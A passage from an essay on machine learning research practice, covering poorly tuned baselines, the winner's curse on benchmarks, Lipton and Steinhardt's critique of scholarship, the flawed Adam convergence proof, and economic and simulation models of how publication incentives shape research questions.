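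Many neural methods that had done well in ordinary prediction did poorly here. A simple linear model that calculated its uncertainty exactly had an average rank of 13.9 among about 50 variants. The best version of a hybrid, which put such a model on top of a neural network, averaged 17.4. The linear model was steadier across problems, but not always better. On one dataset its losses were 7.3 percent of those from choosing at random, while the hybrid's were 0.5 percent. Riquelme and colleagues found no method that did best on every problem and recommended the hybrid as robust and easy to tune.

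These studies make it hard to trust a small published win from that period without knowing how the authors treated the baseline and how many runs they did. They can't show how common false wins were, because Sculley and colleagues chose them as examples. Snoek also co-wrote one of them. Three of the four teams included researchers from Google or DeepMind, which fits the complaint about computing power, since few universities could have afforded the experiments on GANs.

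All four studies also appeared at major conferences, so reviewers of the time did accept papers that mainly tested other people's methods. But Melis and colleagues reported a new state of the art on two datasets, and it's hard to know how their paper would have fared if the tuned LSTM had only matched the previous best results.

### How luck produces a winner

When bidders in an auction have to estimate what something is worth, the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the most, so the winner tends to overpay. Economists call this the "winner's curse". The same thing can happen when many research groups compete on one benchmark.

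As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 20 groups each develop a method that is exactly as good as the baseline. Each group measures its gain with some random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The average measured gain is zero, but the expected value of the largest is

E[largest gain] = σ × m(N)

where σ is the standard deviation and m(N) is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard bell curve. For 20 draws m is about 1.87, so the best group should expect to report a gain of 0.93 points from a method that adds nothing.

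| Groups | Expected best gain (points) | Chance that at least one gain exceeds 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.93 | 37% |
| 100 | 1.25 | 90% |

Errors of this size are realistic. Melis and colleagues found that retraining the same LSTM from different random starting points shifted its perplexity by roughly 0.4 or 0.5, and they regarded a gap of 1.0 between two models as robust. That threshold is reasonable for one planned comparison. But if 20 groups try to beat the same score, at least one of them in this example will appear to improve on it by more than 1.0 because of noise over a third of the time.

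*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows how the bias builds up as equally good models answer test questions one by one. Suppose two models are tied, and each is equally likely to gain or lose a point on the next question. Each model's expected score stays the same, but the higher of the two totals rises by half a point on average, because it falls only if both models lose a point, which happens a quarter of the time. The paper calls this expected rise the selection premium. For models of equal ability, the final leader's expected score is the sum of the premiums over all the questions, so it comes entirely from choosing the leader afterwards.

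The illustration is deliberately extreme, because real methods do differ. Suppose that the true gains of the 20 methods also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best measured gain should then be about 1.32 points. Half of that is real, so the winning method is still better than average. Groups that use the same test data also tend to share some of their errors, which reduces the exaggeration of the winner's gain.

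The obvious remedy is to repeat the winner's experiment. In the first example, the winner's expected gain on a fresh run is zero. If each group instead averages five runs before reporting, the expected best gain drops from 0.93 to 0.42 points. If the test set happens to suit one method, however, the groups need new test data, because more runs can't correct for that.

### Whether later comparisons are any better

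Later studies of GANs suggest that the complaint was still relevant but that Lucic's result didn't settle the matter for larger models. *StudioGAN* (2022) put 30 published GANs into one software library and compared them on a common benchmark. The paper still listed practices that lead to unfair evaluation. It also found real differences between well-known designs. StyleGAN2, for example, tended to make more varied pictures than BigGAN, but of lower quality.

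By 2021, surveys in computer vision, language processing, recommender systems and reinforcement learning had reported poor comparisons with baselines. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) extended the criticism to the choice of benchmark, arguing that many factors besides a method's quality can decide which method ranks first. Even a researcher who tunes every baseline properly can win mainly because the field's benchmark happens to suit the new method.

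With large language models, much of the tuning has moved from training to prompts. A team may try hundreds of wordings on the same benchmark questions and report the best score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, point out that this score need not match what the same tuning procedure would achieve on fresh data. This is the winner's curse within a single team, with prompts in place of rival groups. They propose freezing the shortlist of candidates when the search ends and reporting results over repeated splits of the data. Sculley returned to the subject in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025), which describes the evaluation of generative AI as "at a crisis point" and, as its title suggests, proposes organised competitions as a remedy.

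The weaknesses that Sculley and colleagues described in 2018 have not disappeared, and selection still distorts scores in 2026. It is less clear whether the typical baseline is as badly tuned as it was then. To find out, someone would have to re-run a random sample of recent wins, but these later works either examine one family of models or analyse the problem in general.

### From fair contests to the study of behaviour

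Sculley and colleagues recommended that researchers introducing a method tune the important hyperparameters of every model, including the baselines, and run ablation studies on everything they changed. Both practices would make a reported improvement more believable without necessarily revealing much about how the new model behaves. Three other recommendations are closer to behavioural research.

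Sliced analysis means breaking a score down by type of input. Suppose a new dog classifier raises accuracy from 90 to 93 percent, and one test photograph in ten shows a puppy. Accuracy on adult dogs could have risen from 91 to 95 percent while accuracy on puppies fell from 81 to 75. The overall score would still be correct, but the old model would work better for someone who runs a puppy rescue.

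Sculley and colleagues also asked for sanity checks and counterfactual tests, in which researchers try a model on data unlike its test set. They suggested using pictures with different backgrounds, which would show whether a classifier relies on grass.

Their boldest recommendation was that every paper should report at least one negative result, a case where the new method fails to beat earlier ones. They would have let reviewers treat a paper containing only wins as suspect, and even reject it for that reason. In support they cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method beats another when averaged over every possible problem. The theorem is weaker support than it seems, because most possible problems are meaningless patterns that nobody would want to learn, and a method could still win on every problem people care about. The practical argument is better, since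 knowing where a method fails helps people decide when to use it. But authors could satisfy the rule with a failure on some obscure task, so reviewers would still have to judge whether the negative result was informative.

These recommendations would add behavioural findings to method papers, but they would do much less for a researcher who wants to spend a year studying someone else's released model. The new model would still be the reason for publishing, and its builders would choose the slices and the unusual test cases, probably in the last weeks before a deadline. Apart from observations such as the flailing swimmer, the four re-evaluations compare training methods, so they are stronger evidence that the field rewarded unreliable wins than that it neglected the behaviour of trained models. Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, writing in the same year, were more directly concerned with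 whether papers explain anything.

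## Lipton and Steinhardt on novelty and understanding

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) argue that many machine learning papers leave readers unsure what the authors have learned. They wrote it for an ICML workshop of debates and described four habits they believed were spreading: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to find out which change improved a score, using mathematics to impress, and choosing misleading words. They took their examples mainly from their own papers and those of well-established researchers, because students would find it harder to answer back. This was considerate, but such examples can't show how common the habits were.

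### Explanations nobody had tested

Batch normalisation is a step that developers insert between the layers of a neural network. It rescales the values passing through so that they have a standard average and spread over each small batch of training examples. Networks train much faster with it. Ioffe and Szegedy, in *Batch Normalization*, matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier in 14 times fewer training steps. They attributed this to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", which means that the distribution of inputs to the later layers keeps changing as the earlier layers train, so the later layers have to keep readjusting.

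Lipton and Steinhardt object that the 2015 paper states this as fact without defining how to measure the change in distribution. Other researchers repeated the claim, and one paper from the same year called it well known.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by creating the problem that batch normalisation was meant to fix. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, with it, and with it followed by random noise whose average and spread changed at every step. The noisy network's layers received less stable inputs than those of the network without batch normalisation, but it trained far better than that network and almost as well as the one with batch normalisation alone. The researchers then defined the shift differently, as how much an update to earlier layers changes the adjustment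 a later layer needs. By that measure, batch normalisation often left the shift as large as before or increased it.

Santurkar and colleagues think batch normalisation works because it makes the error change more smoothly as the parameters change, so training can take larger steps. The older account doesn't specify how to measure the shift, so a defender could still propose a third definition of it. That account could also have misled engineers. The team found other ways of rescaling that helped training about as much even though they made the layers' inputs less stable, and anyone trying to reduce the shift would have had reason to reject them.

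Steinhardt admits to the same habit. He once wrote that data with many dimensions gives an attacker more room, but he ran no experiment to check. Neither author wants researchers to stop speculating. They praise the paper that introduced dropout, a training technique, for keeping its long comparison with sexual reproduction in a section headed "Motivation".

The second habit is to report a higher score without the ablation study that would show which change produced it. A team that adds five components to a model without testing them separately has done too little work, even though the additions make it look like more. Lipton and Steinhardt's main example is the study by Melis and colleagues in which well-tuned LSTMs beat newer designs. They suspect that authors are trying to satisfy reviewers, since peer review "places a premium on technical novelty". Many real improvements come instead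 from preparing the data better, tuning more thoroughly or applying an old method to a new problem.

### The theorem about Adam

Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague advised adding more equations to a paper because reviewers would take them as a sign of depth. Lipton and Steinhardt call this "mathiness", a word they borrow from the economist Paul Romer, and illustrate it with Adam, a procedure that many developers use to adjust a network's parameters during training. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published Adam in 2015 with strong experimental results and a theorem about convex problems, where the error has a single valley. According to the theorem, Adam's average performance on these problems approaches that of the best fixed choice of parameters. The theorem was wrong, and it had little bearing on Adam's main use because training a neural network is not a convex problem.

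Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2018), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, gave a counterexample with a single parameter. At each step, Adam looks at the slope g, which is how fast the error rises as the parameter increases, and updates a running average v of squared slopes:

v ← βv + (1 − β)g²

It then moves the parameter by −αg/√v, where α is a base step size and β controls how slowly the influence of old slopes fades. Dividing by √v lets parameters with steep and gentle slopes move at similar speeds.

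Suppose the parameter x must stay between −1 and 1, and the error is 3x at one step and −x at each of the next two, after which the cycle repeats. The three errors add up to x, so the best value of x is −1. With α constant, β = 0.1 and Adam's momentum switched off, the moves settle into the following pattern, in multiples of α.

| Step in the cycle | Slope | Ordinary gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
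| 1 | +3 | 3 left | 1.05 left |
| 2 | −1 | 1 right | 0.76 right |
| 3 | −1 | 1 right | 0.97 right |
| Whole cycle | | 1 left | 0.68 right |

Adam shrinks the one steep slope that points the right way until it counts for little more than each misleading one. The parameter drifts to +1, the worst possible value. Kingma and Ba's proof assumed that the effective step size, α/√v, never grows. In this example √v falls from 2.86 after the steep slope to 1.04 two steps later, so the effective step size nearly triples.

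Users normally set β near 0.999, but Reddi and colleagues proved that even for these settings there are problems on which Adam fails. Bock, Goppold and Weiß (2018), in *An improvement of the convergence proof of the ADAM-Optimizer*, report that two master's students had independently found mistakes in the proof. Bock and colleagues repaired parts of it and left one conjecture that would complete it. Akrout and Tweed (2021), in *On a Conjecture Regarding the Adam Optimizer*, showed that the conjecture was false and proved a modified version.

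Lipton and Steinhardt cite the Adam paper as evidence that such theorems are ubiquitous. One paper can't establish that, but this one does show that reviewers at a leading conference accepted a false theorem in a paper that hardly needed one.

### Words that promise too much

Researchers often name a narrow task after a broad human ability, such as "reading comprehension", and readers then take a high score as evidence of that ability. Lipton and Steinhardt criticize this kind of naming, and their examples include techniques called "curiosity" and "fear", the second of which was Lipton's own.

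Claims of human-level performance cause similar confusion. A 2017 paper reported that a program classified skin cancer at the level of dermatologists. The program had low error only on test images drawn from the same source as its training images, whereas dermatologists must cope with unpredictable changes in their patients and circumstances. The abstract of the batch normalisation paper also claims an ImageNet result "exceeding the accuracy of human raters". Lipton and Steinhardt answer the resulting headlines with a behavioural finding by Pierre Stock and Moustapha Cisse, who discovered that image classifiers labelled pictures of Asian people dressed in red as ping-pong balls.

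### What a reading test measured

Lipton and Steinhardt write that empirical study can be illuminating "even absent a new algorithm". One of their examples is a study that tested what "reading comprehension" meant in practice. Researchers at DeepMind had made over a million questions from CNN and Daily Mail articles by blanking out one name in each of the accompanying bullet-point summaries. A program had to find the missing name in the article. The researchers replaced all names with numbered markers so that a program couldn't answer from general knowledge.

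In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) wanted to know how much understanding the questions required. They sorted 100 randomly chosen CNN questions by hand and checked which ones two of their own programs got right. One was a conventional program that used eight kinds of hand-chosen clue, such as how often a name appears, and the other was a fairly simple neural network.

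| What the question required | Questions | Conventional program correct | Neural network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching exact words | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Recognising a paraphrase | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Using a partial clue | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Overcoming an error in how software had marked the names | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Resolving something ambiguous or too hard for people | 17 | 2 | 1 |

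Lipton and Steinhardt add up the first three rows and report that a reader could answer 73 percent of the questions from one sentence, while only 2 percent needed several. With a sample of 100, the true figures could plausibly be about 64 to 81 percent for one sentence and as high as 7 percent for several. Even so, the test clearly required much less than its name suggested.

Unlike a total score, the breakdown also shows that the neural network's lead came mostly from recognising paraphrases. It shows too that about a quarter of the questions had no answer a person could confidently reach, so a program could score far above 75 percent only by lucky guessing. Researchers planning to spend a year trying to improve the best score on this test would have wanted to know about that limit.

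But Chen and colleagues also beat the earlier single systems. Their neural network scored 73.6 percent on CNN and 76.6 percent on the Daily Mail, compared with 66.8 and 69.0 for the best of those systems. Their conventional program also beat them all on CNN, with 67.9 percent, but fell just short of the best on the Daily Mail. As with the paper by Melis and colleagues, we can't tell from this paper's acceptance whether reviewers would have accepted the analysis alone.

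### From how papers argue to what they study

*Troubling Trends* is mostly about how researchers test and write up their work, and much less about which questions they choose. In its opening paragraph, Lipton and Steinhardt say that the choice of what to investigate may be subjective, and that their advice applies "once the topic is fixed". A researcher could follow all of that advice and still only build new models. The claim that the field neglects behavioural studies is therefore partly an inference from the paper.

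The inference is reasonable, because a study of somebody else's model contains no new technique and so starts at a disadvantage if reviewers value technical novelty. Lipton and Steinhardt also think such studies are worth having, and they cite the discovery of adversarial examples and the experiment in which networks fitted random labels. Another example is work by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who found that the error typically falls steadily along a straight line from a network's starting parameters to its trained ones.

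But most of these papers appeared at major conferences, as did the re-evaluations that Sculley and colleagues cited. Lipton and Steinhardt offer experience but no data to support their statement about the premium on novelty. They also don't estimate how many behavioural studies researchers abandoned or never began because of that premium.

### Why the habits might spread

Lipton and Steinhardt head their section on causes "Speculation", following their own advice to label speculation as such. They suggest that in a field making rapid progress, people come to feel that "strong results excuse weak arguments". A conference reviewer can't be sure that if they reject a flawed paper with excellent results, the authors will fix it before submitting it elsewhere, so accepting it may seem better.

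The later history of their own examples fits this suggestion. ICLR (2025) gave Adam its Test of Time award, praising its practical success and its use as the default for many leading models, without mentioning the theorem. ICML gave batch normalisation the same award that year. Ioffe's acceptance talk had the subtitle "the right, the wrong, and the unexpected", and according to the blog post *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), it covered later research for and against the original explanation. It is sensible to reward methods that work, as both awards did, but the awards also suggest that a bad argument does its authors little harm if the method is good enough.

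Lipton and Steinhardt, like Sculley and colleagues, point to the shortage of experienced reviewers in a fast-growing field. They suspect that newer reviewers are more likely to demand a new architecture or be fooled by an unnecessary theorem. Experienced reviewers with too many papers to review may rely on a checklist and favour formulaic work. Either tendency would hurt a behavioural study, which has no architecture to judge and doesn't follow the usual pattern of problem, algorithm and results.

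Lipton and Steinhardt also blame the press and investors. Journalists like comparisons with the brain, and in Lipton's experience investors are sometimes drawn to start-ups whose research has been in the news. Some investors had funded companies on the basis of a single paper. Lipton and Steinhardt say they can't tell whether the exaggeration in papers attracted the money or resulted from it.

None of these causes can be a full explanation, because the complaints are older than the boom. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers in 1976 for using suggestive names and for mixing speculation with technical claims.

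Lipton and Steinhardt mainly advise reviewers to ask whether they might have accepted a paper if the authors had done a worse job. Suppose one team reports a simple idea that raises a score by two points, along with two ideas that failed. Another team combines all three ideas, runs no ablation study and reports the same two-point gain. The second paper looks more inventive, but the first gives readers more information, so a reviewer who asks this question should prefer the first. Lipton and Steinhardt recommend that authors do error analysis, robustness checks and ablation studies, and privately ask themselves whether they would rely on their own explanation to make a prediction. They also want conferences to accept critical essays, and they want more surveys that strip out exaggerated claims. Most of this advice would improve method papers. Error analysis is closest to behavioural research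 because it requires authors to look at what the model got wrong.

### Objections the authors accept

Several people who read drafts of Lipton and Steinhardt's paper compared research to stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the downhill direction from a small random batch of examples instead of the whole training set. Each step is less accurate but takes much less computation, and training usually finishes sooner. A field that publishes quickly and untidily might likewise progress faster than a careful one. Lipton and Steinhardt give AlexNet as an example. Its creators combined several techniques without ablation studies, and researchers later found some of them unnecessary. But the result was so important, and the experiments so expensive, that delaying publication might not have been worth it.

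The comparison with gradient descent is weaker than it looks, because errors from random batches point in all directions and largely cancel out, whereas authors' errors tend to favour their own methods. Untested explanations also don't average out when other papers repeat them as fact. AlexNet is a better argument for speed, but its lead over the runner-up was unusually large. A paper that claims a one-point improvement needs an ablation study much more, and such papers are far more common.

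Lipton and Steinhardt reply that their standards often require only a few more days of experiments and some careful writing. That was fair for many of the models of 2018. It is less convincing for a large language model, because few teams could afford to retrain one for every component they wanted to test. Lipton and Steinhardt concede elsewhere that ablation can be impractical. Labelling speculation clearly, however, takes almost no effort for a model of any size.

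Lipton and Steinhardt also accept that strict standards could keep out original ideas, and mention economics, where a single paper can take years to publish. They answer that the standards are rules of thumb, which researchers should break if an idea can't otherwise be shared. To the objection that nobody can argue with success, they reply that careful empirical studies, such as comparisons of the functions used inside networks, helped produce the success of deep learning. This shows that care is compatible with progress, but doesn't establish that more care would have made progress faster.

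The remaining objection is that researchers might specialise, with some building systems and others working out why they succeed. Lipton and Steinhardt grant this and don't answer it separately. It is a fair defence of a builder who skips the analysis, but only if somebody else can publish that analysis. If reviewers insist on a new method, researchers who specialise in analysis will struggle to publish, so the objection strengthens the case for accepting behavioural studies on their own merits.

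### What critics have said since

Some later critics focused on how researchers write. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) proposes that the conference enforce measurable standards for acronyms, citations and the readability of abstracts. Such rules might make papers easier to follow, but they would not help a researcher whose study has no new method.

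In *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning*, Sodhani, Jaiswal and colleagues (2020) summarise discussions at a 2019 NeurIPS workshop where researchers presented second thoughts about their own papers. They trace many of the problems in *Troubling Trends* to a culture in which a paper must be "novel" and "state-of-the-art" to be accepted. They also point out that authors may omit a method's weaknesses from a submission for fear of rejection, and that admitting mistakes later could damage a junior researcher's career.

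Lipton soon became more pessimistic about publication. According to VentureBeat's *Why a slow movement for machine learning could be a good thing* (2020), Lipton proposed a one-year, field-wide moratorium on papers and said that merely having papers had become a "useless signal" because even accepted ones were so unreliable. Lipton argued that the volume of papers was hurting researchers who didn't already have many citations and good academic posts.

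Steinhardt went on to study model behaviour and later stated explicitly a complaint about research questions that is mostly implicit in the 2018 paper. In *Measuring and forecasting risks from AI*, Steinhardt writes that machine learning has historically been "obsessed with achieving state-of-the-art accuracy on benchmarks", and that researchers can also use datasets to find out how models work. One example is "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to answer new examples correctly after long training. Steinhardt adds that studying only inputs and outputs has limits, as it does with living organisms.

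Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, cites *Troubling Trends* and argues that reviewers still apply a "complexity premium", treating large models and elaborate theory as signs of depth. Diaz-Rodriguez proposes judging an idea by the behaviour it predicts. For example, a technique called mixup trains networks on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. If this makes a network behave smoothly between examples, its predictions should change roughly in proportion as one image fades into another. A researcher can check that on a trained model without beating any earlier result. Like Lipton and Steinhardt, Diaz-Rodriguez asserts that reviewers undervalue such work but doesn't measure how often they reject it.

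## How rewards steer the choice of research questions

Lipton and Steinhardt believe that reviewers prefer new techniques to findings about existing models. If they are right, critics still have to explain how that preference changes what people study, since researchers mostly choose their own questions and few would admit to choosing one to please a reviewer. One explanation is that researchers gradually spend more time on whatever is rewarded. Another is that individual researchers don't change, but those whose habits lead to publication get more of the jobs and train more students.

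### When one task is easier to measure

A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores may get higher scores but less of what the test leaves out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) used the dispute over such pay to introduce a model of workers who have several tasks. Earlier models had usually given each worker a single task, so a reward could only affect how hard people worked. When workers have several tasks, a reward also affects how they divide their attention.

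A machine learning researcher can spend time raising a benchmark score, which a reviewer can check at a glance, or finding out how an existing model behaves, which is much harder to grade. In a simplified version of the economists' model, the researcher spends t₁ days a month on the benchmark and t₂ days on understanding. Each benchmark day brings a reward a. A day spent on understanding brings no outside reward, but the researcher is curious and gets satisfaction b from it. The researcher chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise

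at₁ + bt₂ − ½t₁² − ½t₂² − kt₁t₂

The last three terms are the cost of the work in tiredness and lost free time. The number k, here between 0 and 1, sets how much a day on one task adds to the burden of the other. At the best division of time, a little more of either task brings exactly as much as it costs:

a = t₁ + kt₂

b = t₂ + kt₁

Solving the two equations gives

t₂ = (b − ka) / (1 − k²)

The reward for benchmark work, a, appears with a minus sign, so raising it reduces the time spent on understanding. With b = 6 and k = 0.5, the researcher divides the month as follows.

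| Reward for benchmark work (a) | Days on the benchmark | Days on understanding | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The researcher is as curious in the last row as in the first and works 50% more in total, but no longer tries to understand anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly analyse a more extreme case, in which the worker cares only about the total amount of work. Any reward for the measured task, however small, then draws all effort away from an unrewarded one.

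The effect of rewarding benchmark gains depends on k, which measures how much harder work on one task makes the other. If k is zero, the researcher spends six days on understanding, however large the reward for benchmark gains. If k is negative, each task makes the other easier, so a bigger reward for benchmark gains produces more understanding too. This is plausible, because someone who works out why a dog classifier relies on grass may see how to build a better one. The critics assume that k is positive, which is most plausible when a deadline is near and there is only time for one more set of experiments.

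Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known conclusion is that an employer may be better off paying a fixed wage, even when it can measure some of the work well. They prove this for a building contractor whose punctuality can be measured but whose care can't, assuming that the job is worthless without care and that the contractor will do some work without extra pay. They think the same reasoning explains a pattern in fast food. Franchisees keep at least 90 percent of their restaurant's sales, while managers of identical company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profits. A bonus might tempt these managers to neglect the long-term value of a restaurant they don't own.

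Only half of this theory applies to research. An employer knows what it wants and sets the pay, whereas a researcher's rewards depend on thousands of reviewers, hiring committees and readers, with nobody in charge. Many researchers earn a fixed salary, but they had to compete for the post, partly on their papers. The theory does explain how an individual might react to these rewards. In *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue that the field would benefit if people rebuilt and compared existing methods, but that a researcher could "just as well propose a novel method" and have a much better chance of publication. They don't measure that difference, and they admit that reviewers have rejected some of their own papers for uncompetitive results. They also think that papers exposing the failures of existing methods are easier to publish than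 papers about new methods that didn't work, which is mildly encouraging for behavioural research.

Another problem is that outsiders often can't tell whether a project failed because the researcher took a worthwhile risk or because they didn't work hard, as Gross and Bergstrom (2024) point out in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*. A community that wants to encourage hard work therefore rewards successes, which discourages risk. Someone who spends six months looking for a regularity in a model's outputs and doesn't find one has very little to show a hiring committee, whereas someone whose new method fails at least has some software to show.

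### Selection without intent

Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argue in *The natural selection of bad science* that research methods can deteriorate even if every scientist is honest and nobody responds to incentives. Laboratories differ in their habits, some habits lead to more publications, and students take their supervisor's habits with them when they start laboratories of their own. Smaldino and McElreath compare this to giraffes, which got long necks because those with longer necks got more food and had more offspring, not because they stretched.

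They tested the logic with a simulation of 100 laboratories that investigate hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Journals publish every positive finding about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. Each laboratory has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100. Careful work is slow, so the chance that a laboratory starts a study in a given round is

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

Careful work also prevents false alarms. If W is the chance of detecting a hypothesis that is true, the chance of "confirming" one that is false is

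α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

The laboratories begin with W = 0.8 and e = 75. These formulas give the following results for two laboratories that don't repeat earlier work, one at the starting level and one making the least possible effort.

| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies started per 100 rounds | 63 | 100 |
| False hypotheses "confirmed" | 5% | 67% |
| Papers published per 100 rounds | 8 | 68 |
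| Published findings that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the careful one. After each round, the oldest of ten randomly chosen laboratories closes. The laboratory with the most accumulated credit in another random group of ten then founds a new one, which inherits its habits with small random changes. Over a million simulated rounds, average effort fell to near the minimum and most published findings were false.

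Smaldino and McElreath then allowed laboratories to repeat each other's studies, and penalized the original laboratory 100 times what it had gained from a finding if the repetition failed. Even when half of all studies were repetitions, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly, because some careless laboratories always escaped checking and those were the ones that multiplied.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) report in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* that an independent rebuild of the simulation confirmed all but one of its results. The exception was due to a programming error in the original, which made every laboratory repeat studies at the starting rate of 1 percent when laboratories were supposed to pass on their own rates. With the error fixed, repetitions rose to nearly 100 percent of all studies before dying out. Smaldino and McElreath published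 a correction but kept their conclusion, because effort collapsed in both versions.

The corrected result is more relevant to behavioural studies than the original. A replication earned only half the credit of a new finding but was certain to be published, while a careful test of a new hypothesis came out positive only one time in eight. Replication could therefore take over the whole field as long as publication was reliable. It lost its advantage once laboratories became so careless that most new hypotheses seemed to be true.

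Smaldino and McElreath's empirical evidence comes from the social and behavioural sciences. They collected 44 reviews of how often studies published between 1960 and 2011 would detect a small effect that really existed. The average was 24 percent, and it did not improve despite five decades of complaints. This is consistent with selection, but researchers who deliberately ran many small studies to publish more would have produced the same pattern.

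The simulation models how laboratories work but doesn't directly address which questions they ask. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) adapted it to the choice of project. Half of the laboratories in this version do safe research that succeeds 80 percent of the time. The rest do risky research that succeeds less often, or never, but earns between 2 and 20 times as much credit when it does. Selection often favoured the risky laboratories, because the few that succeeded became so prominent that they trained many of the next generation. Safe research gained the advantage when students of risky laboratories couldn't inherit their supervisor's success.

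Behavioural research may depend partly on whether supervisors can teach it. A student can learn to add a component, tune it and run the benchmark by copying a more experienced colleague. Noticing a strange pattern in a model's outputs and thinking of the right test for it may be harder to pass on, although psychology departments do teach experimental design to large classes.

Other simulations make the decline look less inevitable. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) gave simulated laboratories a choice between two sets of hypotheses, one more likely to be true than the other. This choice, a rough equivalent of having a theory, was enough to restore careful work even without replication. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) revisited the original assumption that journals never publish negative results, and asked how common or prestigious papers reporting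 them would have to become to counteract the selection. All of these models show what could happen under stated assumptions. Nobody has fitted one to machine learning, where a successful student may join a company and never train students of their own.

### What it costs to come second

Sculley and colleagues cited the fear of being scooped as one reason researchers don't tune their baselines. The best measurements of this risk come from structural biology, where teams work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each shape in a public database, which keeps it hidden until about the time of publication. Hill and Stein could therefore find 1,611 cases between 1999 and 2017 in which teams had worked out the shape of the same protein without knowing about each other (*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, 2025).

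The paper that came out second got 21 percent fewer citations than the first, but still received 44 percent of the pair's total. It was nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but only 2.6 percent less likely to be published at all. After newcomers were scooped, their later work got 34 percent fewer citations, compared with 16 percent fewer for established scientists.

Scientists overestimate both the risk of being scooped and the harm it does. The 822 scientists Hill and Stein surveyed estimated a 27 percent chance of being scooped between submission and publication, when the actual figure was about 3 percent. They also expected a scooped paper to lose 59 percent of its citations, which was far too high. Because people act on the risks they perceive, this fear may influence research more than the actual harm would justify. In a companion study, *Race to the Bottom*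 (Hill and Stein, 2025), the proteins with the most scientific potential attracted the most competition, and teams finished their work on them faster but did it less well. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them less concerned about publishing first.

These results explain hasty work better than they explain the neglect of behavioural studies. If many teams are racing to improve the same benchmark, a student afraid of being scooped has a reason to study something nobody else is looking at. Hill and Stein observed something like this. Teams that were beaten after their first experiments, but before they had deposited a structure, took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams beaten at the last moment. They tended to use the extra time to write more about what the protein does and less about its shape. Machine learning differs in that researchers often post papers online before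 review, so a rival may learn about a result much sooner.

### Authors and reviewers who adapt to each other

The models so far treat the reviewers' preferences as fixed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, let both sides change. Authors either do whatever seems most likely to get accepted or explore a question whose importance is uncertain. Reviewers either check a paper carefully or rely on cheap signs of quality, such as polished presentation and a familiar experimental structure. An author's payoff is

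benefit of acceptance × chance of acceptance − cost of the research

With the benefit set at 1, Liu and colleagues illustrate the model with these values.

| Type of paper | Cost | Chance with careful reviewers | Chance with superficial reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to be accepted | 0.1 | 45% | 65% |
| Exploratory | 0.2 | 65% | 45% |

In Liu and colleagues' model, when all reviewers are careful, authors get a payoff of 0.45 from exploration and 0.35 from writing for acceptance. When all reviewers are superficial, the payoffs are 0.25 and 0.55. Authors start to prefer the safer papers once only a quarter of reviews are superficial, because those papers also take less effort to produce. Liu and colleagues assume that safer papers add to the reviewers' workload, and that reviewers find superficial checking worthwhile once more than half of authors write such papers.

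The field can therefore settle into either of two stable states, in which nobody gains by changing their behavior alone. In one, careful reviewers reward exploration, and the manageable workload lets them stay careful. In the other, superficial reviewers reward safe papers, and reviewing those papers keeps them too busy to be more careful. The acceptance rate is 65 percent in both states, but Liu and colleagues assign a scientific value of 1 to each accepted exploratory paper and 0.6 to each accepted safe one. The value per submission is therefore 0.65 in the careful state and 0.39 in the superficial one, a loss that publication counts wouldn't reveal.

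To escape the bad state, conferences would have to arrange careful reviews for more than three quarters of papers or pay reviewers more than 0.2 for each careful review. A temporary payment of 0.3 worked only if it lasted long enough for the new habits to continue without it.

Liu and colleagues chose all of these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and the loss of value follows from their assumption that safe papers are worth less. If a safe paper has a value of 1.2, the superficial state is the better one. Exploratory work also includes more than behavioural studies, since a strange new architecture is a gamble too. But a benchmark score is the kind of sign that a hurried reviewer can use, and behavioural studies usually lack one. Liu and colleagues also found that if authors could produce twice as many safe papers as exploratory ones, the careful state stopped being stable even though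 reviewing had not got worse. Software that writes papers could have this effect.

### A student's choice

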